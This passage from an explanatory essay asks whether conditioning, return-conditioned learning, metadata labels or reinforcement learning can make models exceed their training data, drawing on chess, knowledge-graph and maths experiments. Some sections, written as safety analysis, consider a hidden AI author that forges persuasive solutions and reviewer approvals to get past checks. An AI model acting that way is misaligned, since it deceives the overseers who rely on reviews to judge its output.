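Zhang and colleagues tested the theory with ChessFormers, small language models with 50 million parameters. The training data came from about a billion games played on the website Lichess in 2023. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each game appeared in the data as a string of written moves followed by the result, with no board, rules or player ratings. To measure the models' strength, Zhang and colleagues had each one play 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

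At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at ratings of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, although the paper elsewhere gives the 1000 model a rating closer to 1450. At a temperature of 1, neither model exceeded its cap, as the theory predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. In 100 games played by the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Its moves matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one blunder, and different players blunder in different places, so the vote tends to remove the moves that lose games.

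Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity. In positions common enough to compare, players' choices varied less as the cap rose. On their account, someone rated 1000 plays roughly like someone rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but players rated 1500 don't resemble error-prone players rated 2000 in the same way. Stronger players may make fewer random slips and share more of their misunderstandings.

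Both successful models stopped at about 1500, so another possible explanation is that this is the limit for such a small network without the board position as input. A larger model with the same cap would help to separate the two explanations. Either way, the effect ended far below master level, while superhuman research requires exceeding the best people in a field.

Zhang and colleagues also found that several language models did better on a reading test at low temperatures. But that experiment compared each model with itself at higher temperatures, so we can't tell from it whether the models surpassed the people they had learned from.

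### Specialists and combinations

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways for a model to exceed its sources. One is voting, which the paper calls skill denoising. In skill selection, the model answers each question as the people who know about it would. In skill generalisation, it combines knowledge from different people to answer a question that none of them could.

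To test all three, they built a knowledge graph, a network of facts of the form "the {relation} of {person or thing} is {answer}". They took the structure from real data and replaced the names with fictional ones, so that no model could know the facts in advance. They then trained a language model on paragraphs about the entries, written by simulated experts who each had their own set of true and false beliefs.

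In one test, 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts and made random, independent errors. GPT-2, a small model, answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but at a temperature of 1 it was about as accurate as a single expert. For skill denoising to work, the training data must therefore contain many sources that make different mistakes.

Skill selection can succeed when non-experts share their mistakes, provided that experts write more about what they know. Abreu and colleagues derive a condition that must hold for two experts, a and b:

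average over questions x of [(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) × (g_a(x) − g_b(x))] > 0

Here r is the expert's expected score on a question, and g is the share of the text about that question that the expert wrote. In other words, whoever is better on a topic should tend to write more of the text about it. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cryptography 10% of the time, and a cryptographer is the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of law and cryptography questions, each scores 50%. If each writes 95% of the text in their own field, a perfect predictor of that text scores 86% in both. It doesn't need a low temperature to do this. The proof that rules out transcendence at a temperature of 1 doesn't apply here, because it assumes that everyone writes equally about everything.

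In the experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert more knowledge of some areas than of others. Each expert knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts. When enough experts wrote mainly about the areas they knew best, almost all of the model's answers were correct. Its accuracy declined as experts wrote more about areas they didn't know.

Skill generalisation was much harder. Suppose one expert knows who composed an anthem, and another knows where that composer was born. Neither can say where the anthem's composer was born, but a model trained on both experts' writing might. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with one billion parameters on single facts, together with up to 80,000 examples of two linked facts from within one expert's area. They then tested it on questions that linked facts from different areas. The model learned almost all of the single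 facts but answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing a common answer of the right type.

Accuracy rose steadily with more examples of linked facts, so the diversity that matters here is in the combinations. Rewording the single facts raised accuracy from 34% to 37%, and rewording the linked ones had no effect. Letting the model write out the intermediate name helped most, raising accuracy to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem into skill selection, because each written step is then a fact that some expert knows.

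A different kind of system can sometimes find the reliable sources even when nearly all the data are wrong. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) describes a method that trains a separate model to estimate how good each demonstrator is. In a test with six demonstrators who made the right choice only about 10% of the time on average, it did significantly better than every competing method that had no access to the true answers. However, the researchers set one of its parameters to match the real share of good choices, which nobody knows in an unsolved research problem.

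### Text that no author would write

Denoising creates a problem for the original proposal, because a model at low temperature no longer predicts what any author would write. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a faithful prediction of 100 tosses contains about 60 heads, in no particular order. At a temperature of zero, the model picks heads every time, which is the best guess for each toss but produces a sequence that looks nothing like real tosses.

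Text can go wrong in a similar way, by falling into repetitive loops that people who write long documents don't normally produce. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) reports tests in which language models had to keep writing to a set length. The temperature was 1, but the program discarded unlikely tokens, which also shifts the output towards common choices. With five different rules for discarding tokens, the older models looped in 96% to 100% of cases, and six newer models in 56% to 81%.

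Sampling can also move a model away from human text at ordinary temperatures. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, drawing on an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, gave the example of chess commentary in which ChatGPT wrote that a queen had been captured when it had not. The model continued as if it had been, and its later moves made less and less sense. Others replied that models can detect and correct such errors, as people do. A lower temperature should prevent some random errors, but it makes an error more likely when the most probable continuation is wrong.

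The safety case for conditioning assumes that the output is what some plausible person would write. The earlier estimates of the chance of an AI author also assume ordinary sampling. If temperature acted directly on the choice of author, a temperature of 0.5 would reduce a 9% chance of an AI author to about 1%, but would raise a 91% chance to about 99%. In practice, the model generates one token at a time, and two authors may begin with the same words, so the effect is hard to predict. Lowering the temperature may help well above the probability floor, but below it an AI author becomes more likely.

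### Could any of this produce new research?

Denoising could help people finish work that is too long for anyone to do without mistakes. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, and a typical mathematician gets each one right 98% of the time. The whole proof would be right about 13% of the time. If voting raised the accuracy of each step to 99.9%, the whole proof would be right about 90% of the time. This could be valuable for checking proofs, writing software or carrying out long calculations, as long as somebody already knows which steps to take.

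Finding a new approach is different, because a discovery is usually a rare output. Suppose that of 1,000 attempts at an open problem, 400 follow the standard approach, 10 use a new one that works, and the rest are scattered across many others. At a temperature near zero, the model follows the standard approach every time. At a temperature of 1, it tries the new one in 1% of runs, so 300 runs have about a 95% chance of including it. Someone who can recognise a solution is better off sampling at a temperature of 1. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that sampling at several temperatures let a model solve problems that it missed in many attempts at a single temperature.

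A rare idea can still win the vote if every other idea is rarer. But researchers in the same field read the same textbooks and tend to make the same assumptions, and making a discovery often means rejecting one of them. This resembles the case in the chess table where everyone shares one error.

Experiments with voting among a model's own answers support the same conclusion. *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* (2025) found that the benefit of voting soon levelled off as the number of answers grew, on both competition mathematics and graduate-level science. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a model on its own most common answers. On the science questions, the majority answer became more accurate, but the share of questions the model could solve at least once in 32 attempts did not rise. Another comparison, however, showed a gain with up to 64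 attempts.

Skill selection gives a model wider knowledge than any one person has. For research, its most obvious use is finding a result that specialists in another field already know. Much of the early AI help with the Erdős problems took this form. Finding such a result can save years of work, but someone else has already made the discovery.

Skill generalisation comes closest of the three to new research, because the answer may be something nobody has known. In the knowledge graph, though, the question specifies which two facts to combine. A researcher usually has to work out which facts to combine, and the systems used to forecast AI papers could rarely do this.

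Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out what they call skill discovery, and Zhang and colleagues deny that denoising is evidence of novel abstract reasoning. A user who wants both a new approach and few mistakes might do best to condition on an exceptional research group first and then lower the temperature. If the model can predict such a group at all, the vote would be among the group's predicted members instead of the whole field.

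## What happens when a model is asked for better work than it has seen?

Conditioning on an exceptional research group is an indirect way to ask for quality, because the model has to infer how good the group's work would be. Developers can also condition on quality directly by labeling each piece of past work with its score, training a model to predict the work from the score, and then asking for a high score. This is called return-conditioned learning, where the return is the total reward from a run of actions. Researchers have studied it mostly in games and simulated robots, where a program can score each run exactly.

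### Asking for a score

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) made the method popular. Its model has the same design as the GPT language models but learns from records of play instead of text. At each step, the record lists the reward still to come in that run, the current situation, and the action the player took. The reward still to come can be included because the run has already finished. The model learns to predict each action from everything before it in the record.

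When the model plays a new run, nobody knows the future reward, so the user enters the total they want as a target. The model predicts the action that would accompany that target. A program carries out the action and subtracts the reward it earns from the target, and this repeats until the run ends. If the target is 100 and the first action earns 10, the model's next target is 90.

Nothing in this training makes the model prefer high scores. It only learns a conditional probability, by the same rule that governs a prompt:

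P(action | situation, return) = P(action | situation) × P(return | situation, action) / P(return | situation)

In words, take how often each action occurs in the data, then favor the actions that more often led to the requested return.

Asking a model for better results can produce behavior far better than the average of its training data. In one test, an agent had to pick up a key in the first room to open a door in the third. Random actions succeed 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 random runs, the model succeeded 94.6% of the time when asked for success. But about 300 of those runs had succeeded, and a model that imitated only the successes did about as well, at 95.1%.

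Chen and colleagues made the same comparison on simulated robots, with plenty of data. On a scale where an expert scores 100, models asked for a high return averaged 56.1, and models that imitated the best tenth of the data averaged 56.7. Asking for a high return had a clearer advantage on Atari video games, where data were scarce. In Breakout, the model asked for a high return scored 267.5, compared with 28.5 for imitating the best tenth of the data and 138.9 for imitating all of it. The model evidently learned something from the worse games that helped it play like the better ones.

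### Targets above the best example

Chen and colleagues also varied the score they asked the model for, and in every task, higher target scores went with higher actual scores. They report that on some Atari games, such as Seaquest, they could ask for a higher score than that of the best game in the data, and conclude that the model is "sometimes capable of extrapolation".

This result is the closest the paper comes to getting superhuman output through conditioning, but the model played very poorly. Its average score on Seaquest was 2.5, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional gamer scores 100. The training data were a 1% sample of the moves an earlier AI agent made while it was learning. Beating the best game in such a sample is much easier than beating the best people in a field.

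*Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of extrapolation, which are producing new sequences of familiar actions and finding actions that never occur in the data. To test the second kind, the researchers removed the best actions for a single situation from the training data. The model had only a limited ability to find them, and a variant that was good at producing new sequences did not fix this. If research works similarly, a high target might lead a model to combine known techniques in a new order but would rarely lead it to a new technique.

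*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that when the requested return is far above any in the data, training does not constrain what the model does, just as it does not constrain predictions about histories that never happened.

### What the data must contain

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved when a user can expect to get the return they ask for. They assume unlimited data and a model that learns it perfectly, and need three conditions:

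- The requested return occurs in the data, with probability at least α from every starting point.
- The world is nearly deterministic, so that an action has something other than its usual result with probability at most ε.
- The target stays consistent, falling by exactly the reward received.

If a run has H steps and each step earns between 0 and 1, then

requested return − average return obtained ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

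Take a run of ten steps, where the highest possible return is 10, and let one action in 10,000 have an unusual result.

| How often the requested return occurs in the data | Largest average shortfall |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.12 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.02 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.02 |

The guarantee in the last row is worthless because the shortfall could be the whole return. The bound is a worst case, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that some problems come close to it. If the requested return never occurs in the data, α is zero and there is no guarantee. This is roughly the situation when a model is asked for work at the max-human limit.

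In a fully deterministic world, ε is zero, so the shortfall disappears however rare the requested return is. But the model still needs enough training data to include examples of that return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example with two branches. On the good branch, a certain action earns 1 each time, but the people who produced the data chose it only 10% of the time. On the poor branch, the equivalent action earns 0.5, and they chose it half the time. A total of 3 is then about 16 times as likely on the poor branch, so a model asked for 3 will usually take that branch.

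Only a total too high for the poor branch to reach would indicate the good branch, and with 20 steps per run, such a total occurs at most once in ten billion runs. A research field could easily look like this, with a promising approach that few people have carried through and a mediocre one that many have. Asking a model for moderately good work then favors the mediocre approach, and the model has no examples of excellent work to learn from.

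Methods based on dynamic programming don't need to have seen a whole successful run, because they estimate the value of each step and can combine the best steps from different runs. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that return conditioning can't do this in general, even with unlimited data, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still calls this the method's "central limitation". In one exception, Chen and colleagues trained a model on random walks through a network of points, then had it aim for the highest return it predicted was possible at each point. It found the shortest paths without expert examples to learn from.

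Brandfonbrener and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may sometimes extrapolate. If the model is simple and has the right structure, it can use low-scoring runs to learn what high-scoring ones would look like. This might have happened on Seaquest, but their theorems don't establish when to expect it.

### How recent systems set the target

Recent applications mostly avoid extreme targets. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025) describes a system that decides which notifications to send. Its designers trained the model to predict a return that a very good run could plausibly achieve from the current position, and used that prediction instead of a fixed target. This was partly to keep the target from straying too far from the returns in the data.

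A closely related problem is to find a new design, such as a molecule, that scores higher than every design in a fixed collection. In *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) say that extrapolation is the fundamental difficulty. Methods that go from a score to a design, as return conditioning does, have a further problem, because many designs can share a score and no example shows which ones would earn a score nobody has reached. Yang and colleagues therefore predict scores from designs and favor designs close to known ones. They report the best results so far on a standard set of such tasks.

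If new measurements are possible, the user can raise the target gradually. *High-Dimensional Black-Box Optimization via Guidance Sampling of Diffusion Models* (2026) combines a generator of realistic designs with a model that estimates their scores. In one version, the target is always the best score measured so far. The program generates a design, measures its real score, adds the result to the data and updates the target. As the best score rises, the target stays close to the data. For research, someone would have to test the model's idea in the real world in each round, which conditioning was supposed to make unnecessary.

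In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues liked that a numerical target lets the user ask for exactly the quality the model can deliver, as their stopping rule requires. But they considered the method more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning when used carelessly, because users can easily enter a number far above anything in the data. In a video game, the result would probably be bad play, but with a text predictor, an excessive request could also change the likely author from a person to an AI.

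### Success by luck

Asking for a high score can make a model choose the worse action, even when the data contain that score. Suppose action A always pays 10, while action B pays 100 once in 100 tries and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1. A model asked for 100 always chooses B, because only B ever pays 100. The model is right that anyone who got 100 chose B, but someone who has yet to choose would get ten times as much on average from A.

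*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives a similar example with three actions that are equally common in the data. The first always returns 1. The second is a gamble that returns 1 half of the time but averages −2.5 overall, and the third is a gamble that never returns exactly 1. A third of the runs that ended with 1 used the second action. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore takes that gamble a third of the time, and its average return is −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3, or about −0.17. More data would not help, since the model has already learned the probabilities perfectly.

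Asking for 1 raised the probability of that result from 50% to 83%, but the method ignores how bad the result is when the gamble fails. Conditioning on success is safer when only success or failure matters. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes it as a conservative improvement on the behavior in the data and says its main weakness is changing that behavior too little when actions have a small influence on the outcome. For example, if two equally common approaches succeed 10% and 12% of the time, a model that imitates the successes will choose the better one only about 55% of the time.

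A model asked for success can also have trouble picking out good choices that are rare in its training data. In another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, with numbers added here for illustration, a good action succeeds 99% of the time but makes up only 1% of the data. The rest of the data is a bad action that succeeds 1% of the time. Half of all successes then come from the bad action, so the model chooses it half of the time.

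Paster and colleagues address this problem by separating the effects of the player's actions from those of chance. Their method, ESPER, sorts runs into groups so that knowing a run's group doesn't help predict the chance events in it. It then labels each run with the average return of its group. In the example with A and B, every run with B, including the lucky ones, would get the label 1, and a request for the highest label would lead to A.

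They compared ESPER with ordinary return conditioning and with conservative Q-learning, an established method that estimates the average value of each action. In the table, 1.0 is the best possible average.

| Task | Asking for a return | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four against an opponent who plays partly at random | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
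| 2048, a puzzle game with random tiles | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

How much this matters for research depends on what the user wants from the model. If the user asks for a finished proof, luck does no harm, because a proof found by luck will still pass a correct check every time. Luck does harm when the user has to act on the output and the result depends on real-world conditions, as with a research plan or a proposed treatment.

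Asking for an impressive experimental result is especially risky. Suppose a treatment has no effect, and some trials have 25 patients in each group while others have 400. By chance alone, about 4% of the small trials will show a benefit of at least half a standard deviation, but fewer than one in a billion of the large ones will. A model conditioned on a benefit of that size should nearly always predict a small trial that showed it by chance. A user who wants reliable findings should therefore specify the study's size and design but not its result.

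### Confused Alice

Jermyn's Alice raises the same difficulty. *Conditioning Generative Models* calls her Confused Alice in the version where she is only overconfident and got lucky on the test problems. The answers to those problems are already known, so the user needs her next answer, and her luck on the test doesn't make that answer more likely to be right.

Someone who gets each problem right half the time will get ten in a row about once in a thousand tries, and will almost never get 132 in a row, the number of Alice's theorems. But an excellent mathematician can still be confused about alignment, and Jermyn notes that proving theorems is evidence of skill at alignment research only to the extent that the two abilities are correlated.

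Suppose that among documents that fit the rest of a prompt, 1 in 10,000 contains a true solution to an open problem and 1 in 100 contains a persuasive false one. These numbers are invented, but false solutions to famous problems are much more common than true ones. If the user conditions only on the solution being persuasive, the solution will be true about 1% of the time.

The user then adds to the prompt that independent reviewers approved the solution. Each reviewer approves every true solution and 10% of the false ones.

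| Approvals in the prompt | Probability that the solution is true | Probability of the whole condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 in 99 |
| 1 | 9% | 1 in 909 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 3 | 91% | 1 in 9,091 |
| 4 | 99% | 1 in 9,901 |

Adding evidence of quality to the condition therefore makes the condition less likely. Three approvals raise the probability of a true solution from 1% to 91%, but they also make the condition about 90 times less likely. A fourth approval lowers the condition's probability only slightly, because true solutions pass every check and the probability can't fall below the 1 in 10,000 chance of a true solution.

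This matters because of the probability floor. Suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a hidden AI that can fake both the solution and the approvals. With no approvals in the prompt, the AI accounts for about 1% of the outputs. With three approvals, it accounts for 48%, the same share as people with true solutions, because approvals rule out honest mistakes but not forgeries.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes. Suppose that 2% of the false solutions contain an error that the whole field overlooks, so every reviewer approves them. Each reviewer could still approve only 10% of the false solutions overall, but a solution with three approvals would have only a 33% chance of being true. Further approvals would hardly help. Shared blind spots seem quite likely in alignment research, where few results have a test that everyone accepts.

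The user can check solutions in our world, which avoids making the condition less likely. They would ask only for a persuasive solution, generate 300 of them, and pass them to three real reviewers in turn. There is about a 95% chance that at least one of the 300 is true, and about 91% of the human-written solutions that pass all three reviews will be true. The first reviewer reads all 300, the second about 33 and the third about 6. But about as many of the 300 would still come from the hidden AI as from people with true solutions, so real reviews don't change that ratio either.

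If the model can't write a true solution at all, a description of three approvals will only make a false one look better.

### A chess model that underestimates the players

Chess allows a cleaner test than research because researchers can directly change a model's estimate of the players' skill and count its wins. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small models on 16 million human games written as strings of characters. The training data included no boards, rules or player ratings, and the models were trained only to predict the next character.

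Predicting the next move in a chess game is easier if you know how good the players are. Karvonen trained a simple classifier on each chess model's internal activity to tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. On the larger model, the classifier was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network of the same design.

Karvonen then averaged the model's internal activity over 2,000 games between strong players, did the same for weak players, and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding the difference to the model's activity should make it predict stronger play, and subtracting it should make it predict weaker play. He had each version play 5,000 games against the lowest level of Stockfish, rated about 1300. Some games began normally and others after 20 random moves.

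| Model and start of game | Win rate unchanged | Skill raised | Skill lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Smaller model, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Larger model, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller model, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The large improvements came after random starts. Twenty random moves look like terrible players' moves, and the classifier rated 99.4% of such games as low-skill. A good predictor should then continue with more terrible moves. Raising the skill estimate countered this inference and restored part of an ability the model already had. Even with the raised estimate, the larger model did much worse than after a normal start, perhaps partly because some of the random positions were already bad.

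After a normal start, the model had little unused ability. Karvonen suggests that the players in the training data, with an average rating of 1690, were already better than the model could play, so asking it to predict even stronger players could not add much. When he raised the model's estimate of player skill too far, it produced illegal moves and random characters. This is a small but direct example of what happens when a condition goes outside the range of the data.

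Karvonen's experiment is good evidence that conditioning can undo the effect of a bad prompt, but not that it can take a model beyond its data, since even the improved models were beating an opponent weaker than the average player they learned from. The earlier chess models that outplayed the people they learned from did so without being asked for a higher level of play. A language model prompted with clumsy or mistaken research may have the same problem as the chess models did after random moves, and removing the mistakes would probably help more than adding praise for the author.

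### Personas and source labels

The simplest way to ask a language model for better work is to tell it that the author is an expert, as Jermyn's opening line for Alice does. Anyone can write such a line, so it makes the prompt almost no less plausible, but it is also weak evidence of expertise. If ordinary researchers and brilliant ones were equally likely to call themselves the world's best, the line would not change the odds between them. An assistant trained to follow instructions may also treat the persona as a request for a certain style. A persona adds no information about the problem, so if the work does improve, the ability must already have been in the model.

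A source label should work better if the model has learned during training what the label means. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested this on a 1.6-billion-parameter model. For the first 90% of training, they began each document with the name of the website it came from. For the last 10%, they left the names out so that the model would also work without them. They compared this model with a standard one trained on the same amount of text.

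Both models then answered questions from ten standard tests, with five worked examples in each prompt. Gao and colleagues invented a suitable website for each test, such as a quiz site for general knowledge, and did not try several names to find the best one.

| Average score | No label | Invented label |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Model trained with labels | 56.7 | 57.2 |

Using the labels after training made almost no difference to the standard model and added half a point for the model trained with them. Training with labels had a larger effect, raising the average by a full point, as much as training the standard model on 50% more text. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, although they argue that results would vary little between runs.

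Real labels had a stronger effect in a second experiment, where the prompts contained no worked examples. On a test of common sense, the model trained with labels scored 54.7 without a label, 53.6 with the label for 4chan (a message board known for offensive posts) and 60.9 with the label for Fact Monster (a trivia site). On a test of elementary science, the corresponding scores were 48.4, 47.8 and 52.4. The paper's introduction attributes the gain of about six points to an invented quiz site, but the detailed results list it under Fact Monster.

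The model had no examples to follow, so it used the label to infer what kind of document it was continuing. These questions have well-known answers, so the label again helped the model retrieve knowledge it already had. None of the tests required anything new, so they could not show whether a label makes a model exceed its sources.

The results partly support Hubinger and colleagues' plan to train predictors on labelled documents, since the standard model hardly responded to labels. But an invented label that appeared on no training document also improved the quiz answers of the model trained with labels, presumably because the model responded to the words in the name. This means that the model didn't treat labels purely as a record of where a document came from. Gao and colleagues also didn't train it to predict the labels, because this slightly reduced performance in early tests. A user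 therefore couldn't check a condition by having this model fill in a missing label.

Training with labels can also make a model worse at using other clues. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages whose hidden structure the researchers controlled. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring that structure from a short prompt without a label, and caught up only when the prompt was longer. A predictor trained this way might respond well to a source label it saw in training but need a much longer description of a research world for which no true label exists.

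## Is reinforcement learning only another way to condition the same predictor?

Developers can reward good work through reinforcement learning instead of asking for it with a label or a target score. Hubinger and colleagues count one version of this as a form of conditioning. If they are right, a developer who trains with rewards is doing much the same thing as a user who describes an improbable world, and runs the same risk of making an AI the more likely author.

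### Reward as evidence

Their version includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the base model gives to a text x, π(x) the probability that the trained model gives it, and r(x) the reward. Training then maximises

J(π) = average of r(x) under π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the price of moving. A large β keeps the model close to the base model, and a small one lets it pursue reward almost regardless of distance.

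To find the best possible π, define

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the reward gives r(x) = β ln(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β ln Z. If we put that into J, the terms with π₀ cancel and leave

J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

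*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this as a Bayesian update in which the base model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and π* is the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole agent runs. One reader of the forum post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* liked the result because it means feedback only extracts a conditioned distribution, which is what we should want from a predictor.

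π* is the base model conditioned on its text passing a random filter. The base model writes a text x, and the filter keeps it with probability exp((r(x) − R)/β), where R is the highest possible reward. The texts that pass follow π* exactly.

The simplest reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The optimum then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). If the base model is right once in 1,000 tries, the optimum is right 13% of the time when β is 0.2 and 96% of the time when β is 0.1. As β shrinks further, the optimum approaches the base model conditioned on being right.

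When the weight on the KL penalty is exactly zero, though, training no longer keeps the model close to the base model. A model that always repeats one correct answer then gets as much reward as one that varies its answers the way people do. Korbak and colleagues call this problem distribution collapse and cite examples from translation, summarisation, story generation and code.

### How far a condition moves the model

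Conditioning on an event of probability p makes every text that satisfies it 1/p times as likely and removes the rest. The KL divergence from the base model is therefore exactly ln(1/p) nats, or one bit for each time p halves. Any other model that always satisfies the condition is further away, because

KL(π ‖ π₀) = ln(1/p) + KL(π ‖ conditioned π₀)

The last term measures everything that training changed beyond imposing the condition.

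A user can get an effect similar to reinforcement learning without training the model, by generating n texts and keeping the one with the highest score. For any given text, u is the probability that the base model writes something with a lower score. The text is kept only if the other n − 1 score lower, so selection makes it n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as it was under the base model. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the texts that are kept gives a distance from the base model of ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. Ties between scores can only reduce this distance.

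| Texts generated | Largest distance in nats | In bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 18.5 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 26.6 | 38.4 |

The cost grows much faster than the distance. A result with probability 2⁻⁴⁰ takes about 1.1 trillion attempts on average. At 10,000 tokens per attempt and a hypothetical price of one dollar per million tokens, that would cost about $11 billion. The user would also need an extremely reliable checker, since one that accepts one in a million bad results would let through about a million of them for every good one.

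Training can sometimes reach the same result in far fewer attempts. Suppose the result requires 40 choices in a row, each with an even chance of being right. If the learner is rewarded after each correct choice, it needs about two attempts per choice, or 80 in all. If the only reward comes at the end, the learner gets no feedback until it first succeeds, so until then it does no better than random sampling.

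*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang et al., 2026) describes how this affects GRPO, a common training method. GRPO generates a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. When every answer fails, every reward equals the average, so the problem contributes nothing to training. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, all the answers in a group of eight fail 99.2% of the time. For a research problem with a success probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, they would practically always fail.

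### Does training add ability?

If reinforcement learning only conditions the base model, the base model should already be able to do everything the trained model can, though perhaps rarely. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) by giving the base and trained models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

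Two imaginary problems illustrate why k, the number of attempts per problem, matters. A base model solves each of them 2% of the time. Training raises the success rate on the first to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts, the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model can never solve more than one.

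Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this in almost all their tests. They compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) to versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same in programming and visual reasoning.

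Some of this could be luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so at least one of 256 random guesses would be right about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound argument for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. This is reassuring but very little evidence. The programming results are more convincing, because it's nearly impossible to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

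The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though only two problems were checked. By contrast, a model trained on worked solutions from a stronger model solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts, as we'd expect when training adds new information.

The result only partly supports the claim that reinforcement learning is conditioning. It's consistent with the trained model's successes coming from the base model. But conditioning on a correct answer multiplies the odds of success on every problem, so it can't make a solvable problem unsolvable. Yue and colleagues observed that loss during training, when single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% but pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

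The lack of a penalty does not seem to explain this result. The original experiments left it out, following other recent work, but adding one with a β of 0.001 kept single-attempt accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much worse. According to the formula, the optimum at that β is practically identical to the base model conditioned on being right, so training evidently did not reach that optimum. Training improves the answers that happen to appear in small groups of samples, which can make other answers worse because the same network produces them all.

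The equivalence is also harder to maintain over long training. Suppose developers train the model in ten rounds, each time measuring the penalty from the model that the previous round produced. The final optimum is proportional to π₀(x) × exp(10 r(x)/β), as if they had counted the same evidence ten times, so a penalty that looks strict in each round hardly restrains the model overall.

Liu and colleagues took the other side of the dispute in *ProRL* (2025). As Cai and colleagues summarise it, longer and carefully controlled training can enlarge the set of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues had left open whether a model trained for longer would eventually overtake the base model.

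Cai and colleagues' experiment suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning lacks examples of how to solve problems that the model rarely or never solves itself. They used five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one of them already a reasoning model. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts, or not at all in 256. They fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then trained it with GRPO reinforcement learning. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

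This large gain required only sixty solutions from an outside teacher, but they were necessary on exactly the problems where the models learn nothing from reward alone. No teacher can supply a solution to a research problem that nobody has solved.

### Sharpening without training

If the ability is already in the base model, a better way of sampling might bring it out with no training at all. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, report single-attempt results on a par with reinforcement learning, and sometimes better. They sample from a power distribution, which raises the base model's probability for each whole response to a power α and rescales:

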